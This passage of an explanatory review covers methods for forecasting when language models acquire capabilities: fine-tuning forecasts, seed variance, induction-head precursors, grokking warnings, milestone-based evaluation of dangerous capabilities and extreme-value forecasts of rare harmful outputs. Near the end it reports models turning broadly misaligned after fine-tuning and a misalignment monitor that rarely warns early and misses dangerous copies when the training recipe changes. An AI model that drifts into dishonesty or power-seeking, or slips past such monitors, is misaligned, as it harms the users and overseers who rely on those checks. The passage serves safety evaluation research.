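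### Fine-tuning weaker models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, look for information in models that still score at chance by training them further on examples of the task. This extra training is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models also stay at chance until their loss is low enough, but they leave it at a higher loss than ordinary models do, and the more examples they get, the earlier they leave it. The forecast uses this shift:

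1. Take copies of a model saved at different points in its training, all still at chance.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of data.
3. Describe the scores for each amount by a flat line followed by a straight rise, score = B + A · max(E - loss, 0). Here the loss is the copy's loss before fine-tuning, and E is the loss at which scores start to rise.
4. Fit a formula for how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D. Snell and colleagues use E = k · (log D)^α + C.
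5. Set D to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains. The resulting E is the forecast for models without fine-tuning.

In practice, Snell and colleagues fit the formulas in steps 3 and 4 together. They used saved copies of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, with 3 billion weights to make forecasts, and versions with 7 and 13 billion weights to check them. On all four tasks they tried, the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then left out the later copies of the smaller model to find out how far ahead the method works:

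| Task | Compute at take-off, relative to the best model used in the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3× |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9× |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9× |

These figures depend on counting any error below 0.1 as a success, which is generous. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to Meta's Llama 2 models, they equated a fall of 0.15 in the loss with an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion weights. The conversion differs between model families, but an error of 0.1 can correspond to a large difference in size. On GSM8K, one forecast also narrowly failed even though another, made from weaker models, had succeeded.

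The Llama 2 forecast concerned APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest model solved 0.16% of them on its first attempt, and the two smaller ones solved 0.04%. Snell and colleagues predicted a take-off at about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the prediction because there was no larger Llama 2 model to test.

This is a real answer to Du and colleagues, since models at chance did contain usable information about the take-off. Fine-tuning lowers the threshold for detecting progress, but a sufficiently weak model still stays at chance. The lead of two to four times the compute is also small compared with OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, which extrapolated a thousandfold but left out the hardest problems. A take-off was known to occur on all four tasks, so the tests could not show how often the method gives a false alarm.

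Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out a skill that is already there. They also expect it to be less effective for AI agents, whose tasks may combine many skills.

### Skills that ordinary prompts miss

At least one kind of model can have a skill before ordinary prompts reveal it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, the models in some runs drew them almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, while those in other runs never did.

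Park and colleagues then tried two alternatives to ordinary prompts on copies of the models saved during training. One strengthened the component for "blue" in the model's internal representation of the prompt. The other used a prompt that asked for a more intense blue than the one wanted. Both methods produced small blue circles from about step 6,000 in all five runs, including those where ordinary prompts never worked.

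The result was similar for photographs of celebrities. Ordinary prompts failed to produce women wearing hats, a combination missing from the training data, within 2 million steps. Changing the model's internal representation began to produce them at around step 500,000.

An evaluator who used only ordinary prompts would have noticed the circle-drawing skill 2,000 steps late or not at all. But nothing Park and colleagues tried worked before about step 6,000, when the hidden skill appeared suddenly. Unusual prompts revealed the skill before ordinary prompts did, but they gave no warning that the hidden skill was about to appear. The delay between the hidden and visible skills also varied from run to run, and in some runs ordinary prompts never worked, so finding the hidden skill did not show when the visible one would appear. These were small image models, and language models may behave differently.

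### Runs that differ only by chance

The extrapolations so far assume that two models trained in the same way will have about the same skills. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their seeds. One set, with 200 seeds at each model size, was trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores fell into two clusters, one near zero and one much higher, with few in between.

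Researchers usually train one model of each size. If the smaller model happens to fall in the low group and the next size up in the high group, the skill seems to emerge suddenly. If both fall in the high group, it seems to improve smoothly. In a similar experiment with counting, Zhao and colleagues found that one seed produced a sharp jump across sizes and another an almost straight line, with the same data and settings.

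On the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, but the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly grew gradually. The exception was the increase from two layers to three, when highly successful runs suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues take three layers to be the minimum size needed to learn the task, though a typical run succeeded only in larger models.

This gap between the first successful runs and typical success might give some warning. A developer who trains many small models with different seeds may find one that has the skill at a size where most models still lack it. This is the same idea as PassUntil, except that each attempt requires an entire training run.

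Zhao and colleagues also used a finer score, each model's loss on the token it predicted worst. This loss can change smoothly, but the scores still formed two clusters. That result counts against the view that sudden jumps come only from coarse scoring.

They could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times. Instead, they took the 0.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open model, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, the scores of the 80 seeds split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above. The loss on the training text did not split, so a developer watching only that loss would not have known which group a run belonged to. With the 1.5-billion-weight version, every run scored around the guessing level or higher.

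The split in MMLU scores mainly separates models that answer in the required format from models that do not. Guessing scores 25%, and the runs near 0% had failed to follow the format. The result is therefore weak evidence about the models' knowledge of the subjects. Resetting part of a finished model is also only a rough substitute for training a new one from the start.

A single training run of a larger model can turn out worse than a run of a smaller one. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Models with three layers scored around 70% when tested on sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but in some the model learned the wrong rule and scored 0%.

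### Attention as a source of chance

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* traces some of this variation to how a transformer learns sparse attention patterns, which concentrate on a few earlier positions in a text. For example, a model that sees the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 can predict the next 9 if one part attends to the previous token and another copies the token that followed 8 the first time, but neither part is enough alone.

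The study tested Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights on this task and on three others, which involved repeating a word, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. On the number task, some of the smallest models never succeeded. All ten runs with 160 million weights did, as did all ten with 410 million, but at very different points in training. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring saved copies of the model, which were usually 1,000 steps apart. (The study tracked the probability, not its logarithm, so a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand could have gone unnoticed.)

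To test whether attention was limiting the model, the researchers took the last copy saved before the jump and replaced the patterns in up to 16 of its attention heads, which control where the model looks, with those from the next copy. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one did. So the rest of the network was almost ready, and the skill was delayed because the model had not yet learned where to look. The method can't give early warning, though, because it needs patterns from a model that already has the skill.

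Further experiments examined what makes such patterns hard to learn. In one task, each cell of a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Small transformers learned this easily when the rows were short. With 512 cells per row, the rule was the same but there were more cells to search, and the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right cells, the same model learned the task almost immediately.

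The study suggests that attention heads search for patterns independently, which would explain why models with more heads find them sooner. Barak and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about parity, finding that training gradually amplified the solution. Nobody has settled which explanation fits language models better, and a forecaster would have something to measure only if the amplification is gradual.

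The tasks were elementary, and the main results come from single prompts. Different prompts for the same task began to work at different times even in the same run, so an average over many prompts would rise less abruptly. *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Chance may therefore matter much more for one narrow skill than for a broad average.

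### A probability instead of a date

If two identical set-ups can produce different skills, no forecast based on the set-up alone can give the right date for both, but it can still give a probability distribution. For example, a forecaster might say that a run has a 10% chance of acquiring a skill by step 50,000, a 50% chance by step 90,000 and a 15% chance of never acquiring it. A developer could then start careful testing at step 50,000 instead of waiting for the most likely date.

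Zhao and colleagues conclude that forecasters need to predict both the probability that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. An average score combines the two, so an average of 40% could mean that every run scored 40%, or that four runs in ten scored 100% and the rest scored zero. In their counting experiment, average accuracy fell over a range of widths before rising again. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

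Estimating these probabilities directly requires many training runs. If ten runs all lack a skill, the chance that the next one has it could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). With 200 such runs the limit drops to 1.5%, but only small models are cheap enough to train 200 times. For a large model, the forecaster has to extrapolate the probability from smaller ones, and the curve relating probability to model size may bend too. Zhao and colleagues did not attempt such a forecast.

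Snell and colleagues express their forecasts as distributions, which usually peak near the true take-off and have a longer tail towards later take-offs. Evaluators can't tell from one outcome whether such a distribution is accurate. They need many forecasts to check whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

Even if take-off times vary between seeds, a particular run may still be predictable once it has begun. In the parity experiments, the starting weights largely determined when a run took off. A measurement taken during a run might therefore narrow the distribution of take-off times for that run, and Howe tried to do this with small language models.

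## Do internal signals give advance warning?

Howe set out to forecast a capability whose internal mechanism researchers already understood, in models small enough to train more than a hundred times.

### What counts as a forecast

Howe's standard for a forecast comes down to these rules:

- The take-off is the moment a score first crosses a fixed level. An earlier definition, half of each run's own maximum, failed because a single outlier late in training could move the date.
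- The forecaster sees only the record so far and may give one warning. The lead time is the number of steps from the warning to the take-off. A warning after the take-off earns nothing, and silence in a run that takes off is a miss.
- Each forecast gives an interval, and the score includes how often the take-off falls inside it.
- On the runs used to set the thresholds, the forecaster may give false alarms in at most 5% of those without the capability.
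- For a blind test, the forecaster fixes every number before the new runs exist and scores them once.

The forecaster measures how far its predictions missed on one set of runs, then makes the intervals for new runs wide enough to allow for misses of that size. With 15 runs in the first set and a target of 90%, the standard formula uses the largest of the 15 errors.

False alarms are hard to measure. If a run ends without the capability, it may have ended too soon, and a warning in it may have been right. Howe therefore built runs in which the capability could not form.

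### Induction heads and their precursor

The capability is copying a pattern from earlier in the same text. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley". A model that copies patterns will also predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs", and will be wrong because the next name is "Potter". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that, within one short stretch of training, language models got worse at predicting that "Potter" and better at completing repeated names.

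The copying takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, adds to each token a record of the token before it. "Dursley" now carries the information that it came after "Mrs".
2. An induction head, in a later layer, looks for a token that carries the current token's record. On reading "Mrs" it finds "Dursley" and makes that word more likely to come next.

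The induction head can't find a match until the previous-token head works, so the previous-token head is a natural precursor. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and never formed in one-layer models. They then changed the architecture so that any head could directly use information about the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text the way induction heads do, and deeper models learned to do so sooner.

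Induction depends on more than the previous-token head. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small transformers to label images from two labelled examples, and in some runs supplied perfect attention to the previous token from the first step. The loss still stayed flat and then dropped, much as it did without help. When they supplied the first layer's whole contribution, the drop came after about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, but it was still sudden. The models also had to learn to match the current token to the right record and copy the answer to the output. They learned matching more slowly when there were more kinds of image, and copying more slowly when there were more labels. The time between precursor and capability should therefore depend on the training data, so a forecaster has to measure that time.

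### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language in which the current token determines the odds for the next one and some passages repeat. The distance between repeats varied so that a model could not predict them from position alone. Another 15 runs were designed to fail at learning induction. Ten used the same language without repeats, which left nothing to learn induction from, and five used models with one layer.

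The test measured how much better a model predicted a random sequence the second time it appeared. A model counted as having taken off when this advantage reached 2 in log-probability on two tests in a row. An advantage of 2 makes the correct token about seven times as likely. The 30 models took off between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning came when a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10.

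The warnings came in almost the same order as the take-offs, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training before take-off. For comparison, Howe searched for the best possible threshold on the training loss, using knowledge of all the take-offs that no real forecaster would have. This threshold gave the same correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case its warning came 25 steps after take-off, so it was detecting the take-off itself. Howe had planned to compare the signals by correlation alone, which would have shown no difference between them.

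The model's copying also improved slightly before the take-off, but the timing of this early rise was unrelated to the timing of the take-off (a correlation of -0.03). This counts against relying on outputs alone to predict when a capability will take off, even when they are scored by log-probability, as they were here. Another way of analyzing the same curve might predict the timing better.

Setting the width from the first 15 seeds gave a forecast interval of 300 steps, which contained the take-off in all 15 remaining runs. A forecast based only on the range of past take-offs would have needed an interval of 1,750 steps.

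Howe then applied the rule, without changing it, to two new configurations. The first used a wider model and rarer repeats, and all 10 intervals were correct. The second used a language with new probabilities for which token follows which, and 9 of 10 were correct. Neither test produced a false alarm, but each included only three runs designed to fail.

### When the precursor is useful for something else

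None of the first 15 blocked runs set off a false alarm, because the previous-token head never formed in them. Howe had predicted that it would form, but in that language the current token is enough to predict the next one, so attention to the previous token helps only where passages repeat.

Real text is different because the previous word nearly always helps predict the next one. Howe therefore designed a language in which the next token depends on the last two, and trained ten more models that could not develop induction. All ten set off the alarm, between steps 650 and 4,400. The head had formed because it helped predict the next token, so its presence did not indicate whether induction would follow.

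Requiring both the previous-token head and the early rise in copying at the same test fixed the problem. This combination gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that could succeed, it ranked the take-offs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

This result complicates the earlier finding about behaviour. If the previous-token head formed as early in the successful runs as in the blocked ones, then copying rose after the head formed, and that rise determined when the combined warning came. Early behaviour would then have predicted the timing very well in this language, although it was useless in the simpler one. It still could not have worked alone, because it briefly gave a false signal in two of the ten successful runs. A correlation of -0.03 in one artificial language is weak evidence for a general rule about outputs.

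### Why the lead is a fraction of training time

In Howe's experiments, the lead time between the internal signal and the capability's takeoff depended on how fast the models learned. The lead was about 975 steps in the original setup and in two new configurations, but halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of examples per step made it 2.35 times as long. In both cases, the takeoff would have fallen outside the original prediction intervals.

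What stayed roughly the same was the proportion. Across 80 runs, in both kinds of language, the warning came at a median of 84.3% of the time to take-off, and always between 74% and 90%. The forecast therefore becomes a multiplication:

take-off step ≈ 1.19 × warning step

The multilinear model of parity suggests why this fraction may stay about the same when the learning rate changes. In its formula, the learning rate multiplies time, so a lower rate stretches the whole curve, and the skill reaches any given strength at the same fraction of the way along it. The model doesn't explain why the fraction should be 84%. Howe suggests only that different skills may compete for the same training signal.

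Howe found the proportion by looking back over finished runs, so it had to be tested on new ones. With the interval fixed at 1.11 to 1.36 times the warning step, take-off fell inside it in all five runs at a new learning rate. But after a warning at step 5,500, this interval runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, a width of about 1,400 steps compared with 300 for the first interval. In the original configuration, that is hardly better than predicting take-off from the timing of earlier runs. Multiplying the warning step is useful when the configuration is new and nobody knows whether to expect take-off at step 6,000 or step 18,000.

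### What failed on grokking

Before turning to language models, Howe tried to forecast grokking in 466 runs on either modular arithmetic or handwritten digit recognition. In some runs, interventions moved the time of take-off by a factor of up to 100.

On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds, or 60% of the delay, and raised no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. It lost this lead when Howe applied it to runs with interventions, some of which held the overall size of the weights at a level where ordinary runs never generalize. The forecaster had avoided false alarms by checking the size of the weights, which the interventions had changed. A simpler probe of what the network represented kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms where blocked runs resembled successful ones.

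Combining that probe with a range of workable weight sizes kept a lead of 12,400 steps with no misses. The range came from earlier research into the mechanism and was not fitted to these runs. Thresholds fitted on digits did not work on arithmetic, and vice versa.

On arithmetic, no forecaster stayed under the 5% limit, and blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before take-off. Another signal, which needed no correct answers, had appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a planned retest, it gave false alarms and turned out to detect mostly whether a run had received an intervention.

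### Public language models

Howe also looked for the precursor in models that other people had trained. In five sets of saved Pythia models, the previous-token head was already well above its starting level after 1.07 billion tokens, while induction was close to zero. By the next saved copy, at about 2.1 billion, induction had arrived. Two generations of OLMo, another open family, showed the same order:

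| Model | Precursor present, copying below the take-off level | Copying above it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion tokens | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 21 billion |

The order is the finding here. The lead times are almost unknown, because a take-off could have come at any point between two saved copies. (The smallest Pythia model also lost much of its induction later in training, so a capability can fade after a correct forecast.)

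These models cannot show whether the precursor distinguishes one seed from another, because the sets Howe examined contain one run per configuration. *PolyPythias* added runs with other seeds, so Howe's conclusion that public models cannot be used to answer the question is slightly too strong. But *PolyPythias* has no saved copies between steps 512 and 1,000, which is when induction heads form. Among Howe's own 30 seeds, the earliest and latest take-offs differed by a factor of 1.31. A spread of that size could fall entirely between the copies saved at steps 512 and 1,000, since training time nearly doubles between them.

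### How other indicators compare

A developer can get a rough date before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to models with 50 million to 7 billion weights:

training steps until induction heads form = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of text passages per step and C is the length of each passage in tokens. For 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986.

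A correlation over such a wide range still allows sizeable errors in a single case. For Pythia's settings, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, but Howe found almost no induction at 1.07 billion. Aoyama and colleagues assumed that OLMo's first saved copy, at 4 billion tokens, probably came after the change, but Howe's measurement at 8 billion suggests otherwise. The formula also gives every seed the same date. It can be used to estimate roughly when to start looking, and the precursor can then narrow the date for a particular run.

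The settings can also prevent a capability from developing. In further experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads never formed when a repeated token was followed by the same successor only 10% of the time, however often tokens repeated. Researchers could use such a boundary to design training runs in which the capability never develops.

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, tried to predict whether a network would grok at all. They measured how strongly the training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps, for many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Combinations with strong oscillations tended to generalize within 10,000 steps. This could save researchers from waiting on runs that won't grok, but it doesn't predict when grokking will happen. High learning rates also increased the oscillations without producing grokking,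 which is a source of false alarms.

The local learning coefficient can be estimated without knowing the task. It is lower when there are more ways to change the weights without changing the loss. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked it through the training of a small language model and divided the run into stages wherever the curve went flat. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. The heads that would take on these roles had already begun to pass information to each other in the second stage, before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. This may be an earlier precursor than Howe's, but Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine only because they had seen the finished model, and they identified the stages from a completed run.

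*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) tests whether the order in which a network learns from two batches of training examples affects where its weights end up. The difference in weights grew sharply before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on a task with nested brackets, and in 11 of the 12 that grokked on translating commands into actions. These counts include only runs that grokked, so they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

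Xu's lead also varies as a fraction of training time. For the commands, the fitted lead was 0.149 · T^1.18, where T is the step at which the network groks. The lead is 57% of training time for a run that groks at step 1,700, and the share increases with T. Beyond about 39,000 steps, the formula puts the warning before the start of training, which cannot be right, and the slowest run took about 115,000 steps to grok. A signal that appears very early in slow runs gives plenty of warning but doesn't help much in predicting when the network will grok.

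At least one earlier indicator had been scored as a forecast two months before Howe concluded that none had. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) tracked the log-probabilities of 100 correct answers and gave a warning when their movement stopped following a simple linear pattern. On 17 new runs, the chosen threshold caught four of the five that grokked and gave false alarms in six of the other twelve. A lower threshold caught all five but gave false alarms in eleven of the twelve. On a different set of seeds, the chosen rule detected nothing.

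A monitor can also have the opposite fault, detecting danger reliably but rarely in advance. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor for a harmful tendency instead of a skill. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice, for example, can make it give dangerous answers on unrelated subjects. The monitor measures how far the model's internal states have moved along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking, and uses this to estimate how often the model will misbehave. It missed only 1.8% of the saved copies that were dangerous. But of 24 runs that became dangerous, it gave advance warning in four, detected the danger at the same saved copy as the behavioural test in 16, and was late in four.

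| Signal | Warned in advance | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe, precursor, simple language | 30 of 30 runs | 0 of 15 | 975 steps |
| Howe, combined signal, harder language | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1,900 steps |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Nghiem and colleagues | 4 of 24 | 0 of 12 | 0 steps |

Step counts can't be compared across rows because the runs differ in length. Wang and colleagues' median is based on only four successful warnings, and its plausible range is 142 to 2,426 steps.

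### What larger models would require

Howe's method starts from a known precursor. Years earlier, researchers had explained how induction heads work, but no comparable explanation exists for most capabilities that developers worry about.

The method also requires training runs designed so that the capability never develops, including some in which the precursor is useful for another purpose. A developer could remove the relevant material from the training data or choose an architecture that cannot support the mechanism. Both were easy for induction. For a broad skill, such as finding flaws in software, it is much less clear which data to remove, and removing a lot of data would produce a model that differs in many other ways.

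Across all the language experiments, Howe's method gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, provided it used the right signal for each language. Even if those runs were all comparable, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 9% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 blocked runs without a false alarm. That many runs are feasible for the two-layer models Howe trained on one graphics card, but not for a model that a company can afford to train only once.

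Finally, a warning signal has to stay reliable when developers change their training recipe, which they do constantly. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the internal shift that had taken about 60 steps was complete within 10, and the monitor missed more than a fifth of the dangerous copies. Without recalibration, the same type of monitor missed all the dangerous copies of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Refitting it on that model's own runs reduced the share it missed to 16%, but refitting requires examples of the model already misbehaving.

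## Can very small success rates be estimated without seeing a success?

For most capabilities that worry developers, nobody knows which internal component to watch, so evaluators have to rely on what the model does. PassUntil keeps sampling until an attempt succeeds, which is rarely practical when each attempt takes an agent hours.

In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues tried three ways around this problem. They split a task into milestones, the intermediate steps an agent must pass. When the agent could not pass one, a human expert helped it, and the researchers measured how much help it needed. As a last resort, they calculated how likely the model was to write one known solution.

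### Splitting the task into milestones

The milestone method estimates the success rate of each step separately:

1. Choose milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order.
2. Start the agent at one milestone, in the state it would be in after passing all the earlier ones.
3. Run it several times from there and record the share of runs that pass.
4. Do the same for every milestone and multiply the shares.

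Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each one 10% of the time. Its success rate on the whole task is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. With 100 runs per milestone, an evaluator will see about ten passes at each, give or take three, and the product will typically be off by about 60%. That is accurate enough to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000. If the evaluator instead uses all 400 runs on the whole task, there is a 96% chance of seeing no successes, and a single success would give an estimate of 1 in 400, which is 25 times too high.

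Both tests take about the same effort if a full run stops at the first milestone it fails. But all 400 full runs attempt the first milestone, while on average only about 40 reach the second, 4 the third and 0.4 the last. The milestone method divides the effort equally among the milestones.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, proved that splitting a task never makes the estimate noisier, provided the agent really must pass every milestone in order. If pᵢ is the pass rate at milestone i, p is their product and N is the number of runs per milestone (or of full runs), the squared relative error is roughly

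- milestones: [(1/p₁ - 1) + (1/p₂ - 1) + …] / N
- full runs: (1/p - 1) / N

In the example, the numerators are 36 and 9,999. Matching the accuracy of 100 runs per milestone would take about 28,000 full runs.

The method still needs some passes at every milestone. If every run fails at one milestone, the product is zero, and the runs give only an upper limit on the success rate.

The estimate also depends on the prepared starting states, for which Phuong and colleagues used human-written solutions to the earlier milestones. An agent may find it easier to continue from a tidy human-written program than from its own untidy one, or harder because the program is unfamiliar. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests from prepared states cannot show whether those states resemble the ones an agent reaches by itself.

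The method suits tasks with only one possible sequence of steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one such task, a puzzle with movable disks. Running the whole puzzle is expensive, so the paper estimates the success rate per step from a random subset of steps. The error rate per step stayed nearly constant as the number of disks grew, which makes it reasonable to multiply the per-step success rates.

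### When agents take other routes

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks, using agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The tasks involved running code, using a terminal and solving logic and mathematics questions. Each task had two to eight milestones. They ran each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times. To avoid relying on human-written solutions, they started each milestone after the first from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous one.

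They graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. Here are five of the ten tasks:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of its interval | Strict grading | Outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
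| Find out who gave no Secret Santa gift | 32% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, the measured rate fell inside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. Under outcome grading, it fell outside the interval on seven, and the milestone estimate was too low on all ten. Agents had reached the right answer without passing every milestone in the expected order. More runs would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

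Two of the seven misses were small enough to be due to chance. In one, the agent succeeded in 76% of full runs and the interval ended at 75.3%. The other five were much larger, even though Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks that favoured the method. They expect worse results on realistic tasks such as debugging a large program, where an agent can fix the errors in many orders.

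The test is weak evidence about rare successes, since nine of the ten tasks had success rates of at least 20%. On the remaining task, modifying a program twice, the estimate was too low even under strict grading. But that comparison is based on a single success in 100 runs, which would happen about a quarter of the time if the true rate were 0.3%.

A missed route could matter more at low success rates. If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts by the expected route and once in 1,000 by another, a milestone estimate that is exactly right for the expected route will be only one eleventh of the overall success rate.

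### Measuring how much help an expert gives

In Phuong and colleagues' expert best-of-N method, the model proposes N possible actions at each step. The evaluator sorts them from most to least probable, and an expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If that action is in position i, the step receives a probability of

1 / (i · (i + 1))

This is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the next and 1/12 for the one after. Multiplying the values for all steps gives the estimated success rate.

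The formula comes from information theory. The values for all positions add up to 1, so they can be used as a prediction of where the expert's choice will be. The less likely the position the expert chooses, the more information the expert supplied. But the formula doesn't account for how often the model would have made progress alone.

Expert best-of-N assigns each step a probability of at most 1/2, however easy the step is. If a task takes ten steps and the expert accepts the first suggestion every time, the estimate is 1/1,024, even if the agent would almost always have succeeded without help. On the doubling task, agents succeeded 96% of the time, but expert best-of-N gave an estimate of 0.4%, which is the value it gives when the expert accepts the first suggestion eight times in a row.

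Højmark and colleagues argue that no general conversion can correct these scores. Adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task hardly changes the agent's success rate, but each step halves the estimate. With enough added steps, the easy task gets the same score as a hard one.

In their experiments, the model proposed 16 actions per step, and an expert guided three runs of each task. The estimates were too low on all ten tasks, even though the researchers left failed runs out of the averages, which makes the estimates higher. The estimates also showed little correlation with the real success rates.

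On hard steps, the estimate could instead be too high. If only one of the 16 suggestions would help and it is second on the list, the step receives 1/6, although the model may take such an action only about once in 16 attempts. Most of the tasks in the experiments were too easy to show whether this happens.

### The likelihood of one reference solution

When even an expert could not help the agent finish a task, Phuong and colleagues used a complete solution written by a person. They calculated the probability that the model would write every action in that solution, including the reasoning, given the preceding tool outputs. This applies the log-probability method to a whole agent task. As with other long answers, the probability of one solution is only a lower limit on the success rate, and for a task that takes thousands of tokens, that limit is far too low to be useful.

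### Why a low estimate is the dangerous error

An estimate that is too high can lead to unnecessary tests or a delayed release, while one that is too low can lead a developer to release a model with a hazardous skill. A low estimate also gives nobody a reason to check further.

In the program-modification task, the milestone method put the success rate at 0.1%, but the agent gave the right final answer in 3 of 100 runs. If 100 people each let such an agent try once, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% at a rate of 0.1%, but 95% at a rate of 3%.

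### From a small test to a large deployment

The methods described so far estimate the success rate on a single task. Developers also need to know how often a model will misbehave across many different requests. A test may contain 1,000 requests, while a deployed model can receive billions a day, including some far riskier than any in the test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the elicitation probability of a request, which is the probability that a model's response to it shows the behaviour in question. They forecast how large the highest elicitation probability will be in a much larger set of requests:

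1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every request in the test.
2. Convert each one into a score, -log(-log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and work out how rare each is. In a test of 1,000 requests, the highest is a 1-in-1,000 score and the tenth-highest is a 1-in-100 score.
4. Fit a straight line to the scores and the logarithms of their rarity, then extend it to the size of the deployment.

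The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume a shape called Gumbel, in which the highest score rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. The highest elicitation probability in n requests then follows

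-log(p) = c · n^-b

where c and b are constants. For example, suppose the tenth-riskiest request in a test of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest has 1 in 10,000. The value of -log(p) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast for the riskiest request is 0.2% among 10,000 requests and 1.7% among 100,000.

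This formula has the same form as the task scaling law, but n is the number of requests to one finished model. The curve can predict the results of sending that model more requests, but not how more training would change it.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict results for larger sets, usually of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability that a model would produce a particular harmful sentence or a keyword in it, so they could make a forecast without the model producing any harmful output.

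They compared the forecasts with a simpler baseline, called log-normal, that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the requests in the test. Ordinary requests therefore largely determine what it predicts about the riskiest ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
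| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
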